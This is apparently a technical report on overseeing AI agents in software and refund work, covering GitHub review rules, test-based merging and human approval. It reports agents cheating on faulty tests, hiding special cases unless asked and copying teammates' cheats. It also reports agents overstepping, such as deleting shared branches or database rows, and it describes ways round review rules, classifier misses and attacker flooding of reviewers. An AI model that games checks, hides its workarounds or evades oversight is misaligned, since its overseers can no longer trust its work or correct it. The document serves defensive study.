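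Results for 2026 models vary widely. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three Claude models on the puzzles with one altered answer. Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 43% of runs, Opus 5.5 in 5.6% and Haiku 5.5 in 3.3%. These figures come from a small company. They aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's 2.9% because Ghosh's agents could run commands and GPT-5 couldn't. None of the three models passed a puzzle with contradictory tests.

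These rates describe what may happen when an agent must pass a check that is wrong and MERGE gives it no other way to proceed. They don't measure how often agents cheat on ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

Telling the agent about the policy may make it more likely to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents problems with one faulty test and forbade them to cheat. When the instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, which is much the same as MERGE, 30 of 68 agents cheated. Without that statement, 4 of 68 did.

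Cheating also spread among agents, with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheating too. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%, so a team that finds a cheat in its shared code should remove it rather than label it. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see an accepted cheat. The main experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the exact rates may not apply to other models.

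Several cheap measures help:

- **Read-only tests.** These stop an agent from editing the tests, but it can still write code that recognises them.
- **Hidden tests.** Zhong and colleagues found that these cut cheating almost to zero, though agents also solved fewer of the normal tasks.
- **A plain prohibition.** One sentence against writing special cases for tests cut Sonnet 5.5's cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to 1 in Ghosh's study, with no loss on honest tasks.
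- **A way to stop.** When agents could flag a task for a person, GPT-5's cheating on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1 hardly changed.
- **A direct question.** Asked for a final report, the Claude models named the special case in all 55 cheats that Ghosh examined. Unasked, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52.

Giving the agent the option to stop requires changing MERGE, which so far returns only allow or deny. The agent should be able to mark a test as faulty, and the pull request should then wait for a person. If the test is wrong, that person corrects it in a separate change, and the agent's code can then pass without a workaround.

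### Which changes can merge on tests alone

Passing tests are the best evidence when a change is meant to preserve the program's behaviour, because the existing tests already check that behaviour. They are least reliable for a new feature if the agent also wrote the tests, since an agent that has misunderstood the request will probably make the same mistake in the code and the tests.

| Change by the agent | Can tests decide? | Why |
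|---|---|---|
| Renames a function throughout the program | Yes, if existing tests cover the code that uses it | The old results should still hold |
| Fixes a bug for which a person has written a test | Usually, with a second, hidden test | The hidden test exposes a special case for the visible one |
| Adds a feature and its tests | No | The tests show only that the code does what the agent intended |
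| Changes or deletes an existing test | No | The standard has changed along with the code |
| Changes a workflow or the settings it uses | No | The checks may no longer run as intended |

Before relying on its tests, a team can put small errors into a copy of the program, such as a `<` in place of `<=` in the refund limit, and count how many the tests catch. If the tests miss most of them, a passing result is weak evidence that an agent's pull request is correct. The trial is worth repeating as the program grows, because new code often has fewer tests than the old code had.

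## How is security approval for authentication code made mandatory?

Even if a change to login code passes every test, SECURITY holds the merge until two members of the security team approve it. On GitHub, a company can enforce this with the required reviewer rule, which became generally available in February 2026. The rule identifies authentication code by file location, which causes most of its gaps.

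### Setting up the rule

An administrator adds the rule to a ruleset for the shared branch. SECURITY needs five settings.

| Setting | Value for SECURITY | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement status | Active | Until someone selects "Active", the rule blocks nothing |
| Target branch | The shared branch | A separate release branch has no protection unless the ruleset includes it |
| Files | `auth/**` | Login code in other folders needs no approval |
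| Team | Security | Approvals don't count if the team lacks write access |
| Approvals | 2 | With 0, GitHub adds the team as a reviewer but doesn't wait for it |

According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, an administrator can require up to ten approvals from each of up to 15 teams. Repositories that belong to a personal account can't use this rule because they have no teams.

The pattern `auth/**` covers every file in the auth folder and its subfolders. A pattern that starts with an exclamation mark excludes the files it matches. GitHub applies the patterns in order, so an exception for tests, `!auth/tests/**`, has to come after `auth/**`. Otherwise, the broader pattern puts the tests back under review.

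Many projects already have a CODEOWNERS file, which lists the people or teams responsible for each part of the code. A ruleset can require an owner's approval, but that is weaker than the SECURITY policy because if the file lists both the security team and the web team as owners of `auth/`, GitHub accepts an approval from either. The required reviewer rule sets the number of approvals needed from each team. CODEOWNERS is still useful for naming individuals and for requesting reviews that aren't mandatory.

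The CODEOWNERS file is stored with the code, so an agent can propose changes to it. GitHub uses the copy on the branch that will receive the change, so a pull request cannot change its own required reviewers. But once a change to CODEOWNERS is merged, the new list applies to later pull requests. The required reviewer rule is a setting outside the code, so no pull request can change it.

### Four changes that affect logins

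Suppose an agent proposes four changes to the shop's website, each in its own pull request. The table shows which ones the security team has to approve.

| Change | `auth/**` only | With tests excluded |
|---|---|---|
| `auth/login.py`: a new way to compare passwords | Yes | Yes |
| `auth/tests/test_access.py`: one test deleted | Yes | No |
| `web/filters.py`: addresses that start with `/preview` skip the login check | No | No |
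| `config/site.yml`: sessions last 30 days instead of 30 minutes | No | No |

The filter decides which requests need a login. With this change, anyone can open a page under `/preview`, even though the password code is untouched. The longer session lets someone who steals a laptop use the customer's account for a month. Both changes affect who can get in, so SECURITY as worded covers them, but the path rule misses them.

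MERGE relies on tests, so excluding them from security approval is risky, even if it seems reasonable because they don't run on the live site and agents write many of them. An agent might delete a slow test that checks that the account page can't be opened without logging in. The remaining tests pass, so the deletion merges without a reviewer. A week later, another pull request changes the filter so that `/account` skips the login check. This also merges, because the only test that would have failed is gone. The account page is now public, and nobody on the security team has seen either change.

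A file pattern can't distinguish adding a test from deleting one. The shop can work around this by having agents put new tests in `auth/tests/new/` and excluding only that folder from required security approval. Changes to existing tests still need approval, and the security team can move a new test to the main folder once someone has read it.

To catch the filter and the session setting, the shop has to add their paths:

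```
auth/**
!auth/tests/new/**
web/filters.py
config/session.yml
```

The last line assumes the shop has moved the session settings into their own file. If that line listed `config/site.yml` instead, two specialists would have to approve every change to the site's opening hours. The list also needs the file that records the login library's version, since updating the library can change how logins work without changing the shop's own code.

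Such a list goes out of date when someone puts login code in a new place. The opposite approach starts with `*`, which covers everything, and excludes folders that clearly don't matter, such as product descriptions. A new folder then gets a review by default, just as Cedar denies a call that no policy permits. This is safer but creates far more review work. In an ArmorCode survey of 200 senior security and technology leaders, reported in Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026), 40% already called the volume of AI-generated code awaiting human review their top software security challenge. Review by default suits a small repository that contains little besides login code.

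### Scanners, labels and classifiers

A ruleset can also require code scanning, in which a program searches the code for vulnerabilities. GitHub blocks the merge if the scan finds a problem above a chosen severity, hasn't finished, or isn't set up. Copilot's agent has scanned its own code since October 2025, but only the ruleset makes merging depend on the result.

Help Net Security describes two kinds of scan. CodeQL builds a model of the code and searches it for vulnerability patterns, such as user input that ends up in a database command. GitHub's AI Scanning analyzes how the code behaves and can find flaws in business logic. CodeQL would probably miss the `/preview` filter, since public pages are supposed to skip the login check and the code doesn't show which pages the shop wants to be public. AI Scanning has a better chance of catching it, but it would lack the same information. Both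 scans could also miss a 30-day session, since that length is normal on many websites.

Scanners raise false alarms as well. In a study by the security company Forescout, researchers checked 312 possible vulnerabilities in networking software and confirmed 99, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). The automated analysis took about 10 hours, and checking the results took about 80.

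Another option is to classify each change by what its author wrote about it. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and descriptions of 33,596 pull requests by agents for words such as "password", "token" and "patch". They read all 2,598 matches and found that only 49.8% were about security. The share was 100% for "vulnerability" and "encryption", but between 13% and 37% for broad words such as "patch", "compliance" and "token".

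Those figures measure false alarms. The researchers didn't count security changes that contained none of the words, which are the bigger problem for SECURITY. Agents often added or extended login functions as part of a larger feature without describing the work as a security change. A label such as "security" has the same weakness if the author has to add it. The required reviewer rule also ignores labels, so the shop would need a separate required check that fails until the security team has approved the labelled change.

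A language model that reads the changed code might catch problems that a word search would miss, such as a filter that now skips the login check. It could also make mistakes or follow an instruction hidden in the code. The shop should therefore use it only to add reviews beyond those the path rule already requires. A wrong answer then either takes some of the team's time or leaves a gap that would have existed without the model.

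### Who may approve an agent's change

GitHub doesn't count an approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change. If a member of the security team asks Copilot to fix the login page, two other members have to approve the fix, so the team needs at least three people. A team of three can merge the fix only when both other members are available.

GitHub documents this exclusion for Copilot. If another company's agent has its own account, GitHub may treat the person who instructed it as an independent reviewer, so teams using such an agent should test whether that person's approval counts.

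A reviewer who corrects a line on the agent's branch and then approves the pull request has approved her own code. A ruleset can prevent this by requiring an approval from someone other than the last person to push a change.

Since September 2026, administrators can let Copilot submit an approval that counts like a colleague's, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. This feature is a preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen file paths. Every Copilot review now also includes an opinion on whether the change is ready to approve, but this opinion doesn't affect the merge.

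GitHub doesn't explain in the announcement or the documentation how these approvals interact with required teams. A team's quota needs approvals from members of that team, so Copilot's approval should count only towards the repository's general number. If so, it can't replace either of the two security reviewers. But if an organization wrote SECURITY as "two approvals" without naming a team, Copilot could provide one of them. It is safest to name the team, exclude every path on the security list from Copilot's approvals, and confirm with a harmless trial change that merging still requires approval from two people.

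In August, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot can automatically review pull requests by bots, including its own coding agent. If Copilot's approvals are also switched on, the same product might write a change and approve it, much like the two agents in Project Vend that shared a model and its blind spots. According to GitHub, Copilot also takes its review instructions from the branch under review. In another form of circular verification, an agent could add "long sessions are intentional" to those instructions in the same pull request that lengthens sessions.

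AI reviewers can miss many critical bugs. In GitHub's own tests on 219 proposed changes from open-source projects, two models working together caught 66.2% of critical bugs and the best arrangement with one model caught 61.3%, Help Net Security reports. These were bugs of all kinds, so the rate for login flaws may be higher or lower. The most thorough tier typically took 12 minutes and cost $7.90 per review, which is fast and cheap enough for a first review before the specialists start. The UK Ministry of Justice's developer guide similarly allows Copilot reviews, but not as a replacement for human or security review.

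### Outdated approvals and ways around the rule

If an agent pushes another commit after two specialists have approved its change to the login page, both approvals still count unless the ruleset dismisses outdated ones, so the new code can merge without review. With that setting on, GitHub records the changes each reviewer approved and cancels the approval if those changes later differ. Clicking "Update branch" can also cancel approvals, even when the agent has written nothing new.

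The setting creates extra work because agents respond to comments with new commits. If a reviewer leaves three comments at different times, Copilot may push three commits, each of which cancels the earlier approvals. GitHub recommends submitting comments together. Reviewers can also wait to approve until the agent has finished.

GitHub offers the last-pusher requirement as a compromise that keeps old approvals and requires one new approval after the latest change. This is too weak on its own for SECURITY, because only one person would have to see the final version, and GitHub doesn't say that this person must belong to the security team. GitHub calls dismissing old approvals the safer choice where someone might add unapproved code to an approved pull request.

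A reviewer who finds a problem can select "Request changes", which blocks the merge. But if she isn't available, anyone with write access can dismiss her review. Since July 2026, administrators can choose which users, teams and apps may dismiss reviews, according to GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets*. For SECURITY, only the security team should have this permission, never the agent's app.

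Two kinds of permission defeat the whole rule:

- **Bypassing it.** A ruleset can exempt certain roles, teams or apps. If an agent's app is on the list, perhaps because someone wanted it to publish releases, the agent can merge login code without any approval. A shop may want one or two people on the list for emergencies, with a review afterwards.
- **Editing it.** Anyone with administrator access to the repository can switch off the repository's own ruleset, merge a change and switch it back on. The company can reduce this risk by setting the rule for the whole organisation, so that fewer people control it. The agent's credentials should never include administrator access.

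The security team should also review the files that control the other checks. When GitHub previewed the rule in November 2025, its example required two approvals for workflow files. Adding `.github/**` to the list covers those files and some of Copilot's review instructions. CODEOWNERS can also be in the main folder or `docs/`, and Copilot reads instructions from other files such as `AGENTS.md` and `REVIEW.md`, so these files need their own lines. A merge then needs the security team's approval even if the change has already led Copilot to approve it.

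### How maintainers have treated agents' security changes

Siddiq and colleagues also examined the outcomes of the 1,293 pull requests they had confirmed as security-related. These came from five agents in AIDev, one of the datasets Soualhi and Suleiman used, and mostly date from spring and summer 2025. For comparison, Siddiq's team collected 634 security-related pull requests by people in some of the same projects.

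| Pull requests | Share merged | Median time from opening to closing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, security-related | 61.5% | 3.9 hours |
| Agents, other | 77.3% | 7 minutes |
| Humans, security-related | 79.2% | 7.0 hours |
| Humans, other | 83.5% | 4.4 hours |

Siddiq and colleagues conclude that maintainers scrutinise agents' security changes more closely, and agents' security-related pull requests received more than twice as many comments as their other ones. But much of the difference in merge rates between the two groups has other causes. OpenAI's Codex wrote about two-thirds of all the agents' pull requests but only about a fifth of the security-related ones, and maintainers merged most of its work within minutes. For four of the five agents, merge rates for the two groups differed by less than six percentage points.

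Maintainers merged security-related pull requests about as often as others when the descriptions were short or medium-length. The difference was clear only when descriptions exceeded 69 words, with 53.4% of security-related pull requests merged against 60.2% of others. The researchers did not adjust for description length when they compared agents with humans, so the 18-point gap between agents' and humans' security-related changes may also partly reflect size.

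The times are more useful for judging whether SECURITY needs enforcement. Half of Codex's security-related pull requests closed within about four minutes, and maintainers merged 87% of those that closed. Some developers may have read the code before the agent opened the pull request, but four minutes is hardly enough for two specialists to find the request, read the change and approve it. Changes to security settings and compliance files, which would include lengthening a session, had a median time of 52 minutes, compared with ten hours for new security features. Without a mandatory review, a one-line change to a setting can easily get too little attention.

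The researchers also looked for early signs that maintainers would reject a security-related change. Rejected pull requests were larger on average, with 2,720 changed lines against 1,873, and had slightly longer titles. A security-related word in the title made little difference. The model that found the most rejections, trained on titles and descriptions, identified 85% of them, but almost half of the pull requests it flagged had been merged. Maintainers also reject changes for reasons unrelated to security, and can merge a flaw they don't notice. A security team therefore shouldn't use such a model to decide which login changes to read.

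## Do approvals by people stop bad actions?

REFUND and SECURITY both end with a person's decision, on the assumption that the person will notice a bad refund or a flawed login change and refuse it. People are less likely to notice when they approve many requests and nearly all of them are harmless, a decline in attention called approval fatigue. People stopped about 14% of the bad actions in one experiment with AI agents and about 60% in another.

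### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the larger experiment, which the company used to justify a change to its coding agent. Claude Code used to ask the user before most commands. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default, so that an automated classifier decides instead.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

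Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Careless testers may be overrepresented in the later group, because someone who clicks through prompts without reading them reaches the fiftieth sooner. Fatigue within a session also can't explain most of the failures, since about five in six testers missed the command even when it appeared early.

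### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the system, which handles an action in up to four steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run at once. So do actions that match narrow rules the user has set.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run, because the user can review and undo them later.
3. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to the classifier, which is a language model. It gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
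4. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, which might contain planted instructions.

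On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%, or about 40. The quick answer alone would have wrongly blocked about 850. But among 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the second look raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for the full process could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

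In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The tests of NOMOS showed the same difficulty in judging how much a customer's "yes" covers.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops if no user is present. Otherwise it goes back to manual approvals, the same kind of check that did badly in the experiment. A user who knows that the classifier has just blocked three actions may read the next prompt more carefully, but the experiment didn't test that.

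According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

### What a second check adds

A cautious company might let a command run only if both the classifier and a person allow it. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands in total, so both checks blocked 937 − 800 = 137 commands and both allowed 1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6 = 110.

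| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), six more than the classifier alone (89.0%). People would have had to answer every prompt in 1,053 sessions to stop those six.

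If the two checks had failed independently, testers would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They caught 6, or about 5%. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so the human check added less protection than it would have if the two checks had tended to miss different commands.

The order of the checks matters even more. Suppose the classifier only raises an alarm and a person makes the final decision. If people approved flagged commands as readily as these testers did, they would approve 800 of the 937, and the two checks together would stop only 137, or 13%. A warning would presumably make people more careful, but a company that lets them overrule the classifier is relying on that. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve certain "hard deny" actions, such as sending secrets outside the company.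 A user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. REFUND similarly denies refunds to unverified customers instead of sending the requests to a supervisor who might approve them.

### Commands and plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely than single commands.

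The approval rate alone can't show how well people review. Users who approve 97% of 1,000 prompts reject 30. If five of the 1,000 are dangerous, those 30 could include all five or none. The experiment with planted prompts measured how often users catch dangerous commands, but nobody has reported the same experiment for plans. A user who rejects a plan because it uses the wrong software library might still miss a step that deletes the backups. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands.

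There are still good reasons to expect people to judge plans better than commands. Users review a plan once, in plain language, but they may have to review dozens of commands, which can be hard to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports about agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the script run any code it contains.

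However, approving a plan can't replace checking the individual tool calls. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it started deleting branches from the shared server. A person would probably have approved a plan that used the same words.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. Of those with auto mode, 2.4% did.

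These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the system flags in each mode. The figures in this example are invented:

| | All sessions | Flagged | Seriously harmful | Share of flagged sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 10,000 | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| Auto mode | 10,000 | 250 | 6 | 2.4% |

Serious harm is equally common in both modes, yet manual approval looks two and a half times as bad. A fair comparison needs the total number of sessions in each mode, which Anthropic doesn't give. Users also chose their mode at the time, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. But auto mode sessions can run longer without a break, which gives them more opportunity for harm. It is therefore unclear which mode the comparison unfairly favors overall.

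People also don't always read every prompt in "manual" sessions. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. This fairly reflects how people use the product, but it is weaker evidence of what an attentive reviewer could achieve.

### How far the 13.6% applies

Anthropic sells Claude Code, which is more attractive with fewer interruptions, so the company has an interest in finding that human review works poorly. The set-up may have contributed to that result, because the testers were working on an unfamiliar project and would have lost nothing of their own if a folder had been deleted. Developers might read more carefully when a command could destroy a month of their own work.

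The task also differs from the approvals in REFUND and SECURITY. A supervisor with the order record on her screen can compare a $250 refund with what the customer paid, which is easier than working out what a long shell command does. A security specialist reads one change at length. But Anthropic's planted commands were "clearly dangerous", and a false story about a broken table or a subtle flaw in login code is less obvious. The 13.6% could therefore be too low or too high for either kind of approval.

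People did much better in an independent experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, payments and similar tasks. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

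| | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|
| People deciding on each action | About 60% |
| Automated reviewer | About 54% |
| People's own rules, set in advance | About 40% |

The gap between the first two is probably small enough to be due to chance. The task was easier than Anthropic's because there were only 18 prompts, they described the actions in plain words, and more than a third of them deserved a refusal, which gave people a reason to keep looking for bad requests. Some approvals may also have been sensible, since overreach isn't always harmful.

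The poor result for rules matters to anyone writing a conditional policy, because people had approved most of the excess actions that went ahead. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. REFUND's rule for amounts over $100 is also an "ask" rule, so it gives no protection if the supervisor always agrees.

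The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people can't safely approve actions every few steps, but notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so the test provides little evidence about how much the classifier adds to the models' own resistance. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported security researcher Johann Rehberger's claim that one of his attacks gets past auto mode 80% of the time.

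A long run of approvals is also poor evidence that an agent deserves more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. A shop could test how well its supervisors review refunds by copying Anthropic's method and occasionally adding a bad request that can't pay out.

### Code review under a growing load

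SECURITY requires two specialists to read the code, which takes time, and agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

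The company reached its goal after ten months. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | About 39% | About 21% |
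| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

People were reviewing more than before, even though the shares fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number that got a written comment from a reviewer rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. She may have read the code in those pull requests, but approval without comment leaves no evidence of it.

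Careful review also remained slow. Among merged pull requests that got a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase. The company kept up by letting more changes skip this queue, including through automatic approval. A mandatory rule like SECURITY prevents that for login code, so either the security team makes time to review the changes or the changes wait.

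Reverts, in which a team undoes a merged change, did not become more common as a share of all pull requests. That might suggest that automated review had replaced people at no cost, but He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. The revert rate is a weak measure for several reasons:

- Somebody has to notice the problem before anyone can undo the change. A flaw that lets an intruder log in may go unnoticed for months, and people were now reviewing a smaller share of the changes.
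- Teams often repair a fault with another change. He and colleagues looked for extra bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change and found no clear excess, but they couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same code.
- A stable share can hide a growing number. At the usage levels of April 2026, AI adoption went with about 1.4 times as many reverts per developer and 1.8 times as many pull requests.
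- Code that works but is hard to maintain rarely leads to a revert.

The evidence also comes from one company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. In its older code, the gain in output was small and could have been due to chance.

Open-source projects show a similar lack of visible review. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests that people had written with an agent's help had no review or comment from another person. The share was 19.8% for pull requests people wrote alone and below 2% for those an agent opened under its own account. Part of the gap between the two agent figures comes from the counting method. A developer's comments on an agent's code count as outside review if the agent submitted it, but her own reading of the code doesn't count if she submitted it under her name. Gao and colleagues suggest that the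 AI-assisted changes may also have been easier.

### What reviewers report

Two surveys of reviewers were published in autumn 2026. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August. The developers compared the present with the time before AI-assisted coding, and only some of them answered each question.

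| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | Yes | The opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with reviews is harder | 56% | 22% |
| Reviews are less thorough than the reviewer wanted more often | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster is more common | 42% | 13% |
| Code review is more draining | 56% | 24% |

Most of these developers thought AI had made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. People with too many reviews have the most reason to try the tools, so this doesn't show that the tools add to the load. Only about 9% of the developers invited took part, and those who felt overloaded may have been more likely to respond, or less likely because they were too busy.

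Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, collected 239 responses from reviewers in 31 countries. Of these reviewers, 77.8% said more pull requests needed review after AI-written ones became common in their projects. If all the tests passed, 73.6% said they would probably accept a simple cleanup by an AI without further explanation. Only 5.4% would do the same for an AI's change to authentication or other security-sensitive code, and 8.4% for a person's.

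Reviewers therefore seem to agree with SECURITY that login code needs more than passing tests, whoever wrote it. But they don't always act on that view, judging by how quickly maintainers closed Codex's security-related pull requests in 2025.

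## Which actions should wait for a person, and where should the limit lie?

Reviewers who get too many requests fall behind or stop reading them carefully, so a company has to choose which actions are worth their time. Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, asked on a panel in late 2025 whether a support agent should be able to refund $100 or $200 on its own, according to Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI requires rethink of cloud security strategy*. A company can make a rough estimate of the right limit from four numbers.

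### When a review pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong one, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of the review, including the delay. A review pays when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. For a refund, *L* is roughly the amount refunded, since the shop loses that full amount if it owed the customer nothing.

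Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of refunds are wrong and a review costs $4, perhaps $2.50 for five minutes of an employee's time and $1.50 for the customer's wait. If supervisors catch 60% of the bad refunds, reviewing a $100 refund costs $4 and prevents an average loss of $1.20. The break-even amount is 4 / (0.02 × 0.6), or about $333. It rises to about $1,471 if supervisors catch only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous shell commands. Nobody has shown that this rate applies to refunds, so the higher figure only shows how sensitive the limit is to *d*, the share of bad refunds that supervisors catch.

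| Share of refunds that are wrong | Break-even if reviewers catch 60% | Break-even if reviewers catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $667 | $2,941 |
| 2% | $333 | $1,471 |
| 5% | $133 | $588 |

With *p* at 2%, REFUND's $100 limit is too strict. It would be right if about one refund in 15 were wrong, or if a review cost only $1.20. But a shop with a new agent doesn't know *p* yet, which is a good reason to start with a low limit.

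Poor reviewers lead to a higher limit because their reviews cost as much as good ones but prevent less loss, so fewer are worth doing. The higher limit doesn't make a $1,000 refund safe to pay automatically, and the shop may do better to improve the review, for example by showing supervisors the order record.

Small changes in the estimates can reverse the decision. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds similarly abrupt switches in a mathematical model of a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. But a wrong choice near the break-even point costs little. If the break-even refund is $333, reviewing a $300 refund wastes 40 cents.

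The cost of a whole case also depends on how often the agent reaches the step that needs approval, and the formula in *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) includes this frequency. If a coding agent runs forty commands and then opens one pull request, a person who approves only the pull request makes one decision instead of forty. Users seem to accept this kind of limited approval. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of people who use the agent OpenClaw, users objected to confirming steps they had already authorised, but not to approval itself. One user required approval only for outgoing messages.

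### How many requests people can handle

A shop that handles 1,000 refunds a day and sends 10% of them for approval, at five minutes each, needs 8.3 hours of review a day, which is more than one employee's full working day. If a lower limit sends 30% for approval, the review takes 25 hours. A single reviewer would then have about a minute and a half for each request, and *d* would probably fall.

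*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this effect. A language model and some fixed rules scored 125 actions by coding agents for risk, and those above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set number of requests, after which the catch rate fell by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50 requests, sending every action to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through. The best threshold sent 72% of all actions to the reviewer and let 22% of the dangerous ones through. The simulation shows that if reviewers tire at all, extra requests can use up the attention that a dangerous one needs. It can't show how quickly real people tire, because Turan assumed the reviewer's decline.

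An attacker can exploit that. In the same simulation, a strict guard sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25. After the attacker had added 50 harmless actions, a malicious one had a 40% chance of approval. With a guard that sent only 26% of routine actions, the chance stayed at zero until the attacker had added about 100. A fraudster could try the same on a shop by filing many honest-looking claims above the limit before the false one.

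*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company should slow the process down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Customers then wait longer, but reviewers can still spend five minutes on each request.

A shop can also choose more carefully which refund requests to review. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) points out that a reviewer who rechecks reliable work has less time for fragile work. A limit based on amount causes this problem when large refunds are safer than small ones. Suppose a long-standing customer requests $400 for a parcel that the warehouse has already received, and the chance of error is 0.2%. If review catches 60% of errors, reviewing this request prevents an average loss of 48 cents. Reviewing a $150 claim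 from a week-old account with a 10% chance of error prevents an average loss of $9. If its records can support such estimates, the shop should review the $150 claim and pay the $400 one without review.

### Wrong refusals, fraud and irreversible losses

Reviewers also refuse honest customers. If they wrongly refuse a share *f* of the good refunds, and each refusal costs the shop *F* in lost business, a review pays only when

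$$p \times d \times L > c + (1-p) \times f \times F$$

If *f* is 1% and *F* is $150, wrong refusals add about $1.47 to the cost of each review, which raises the break-even amount from $333 to about $456.

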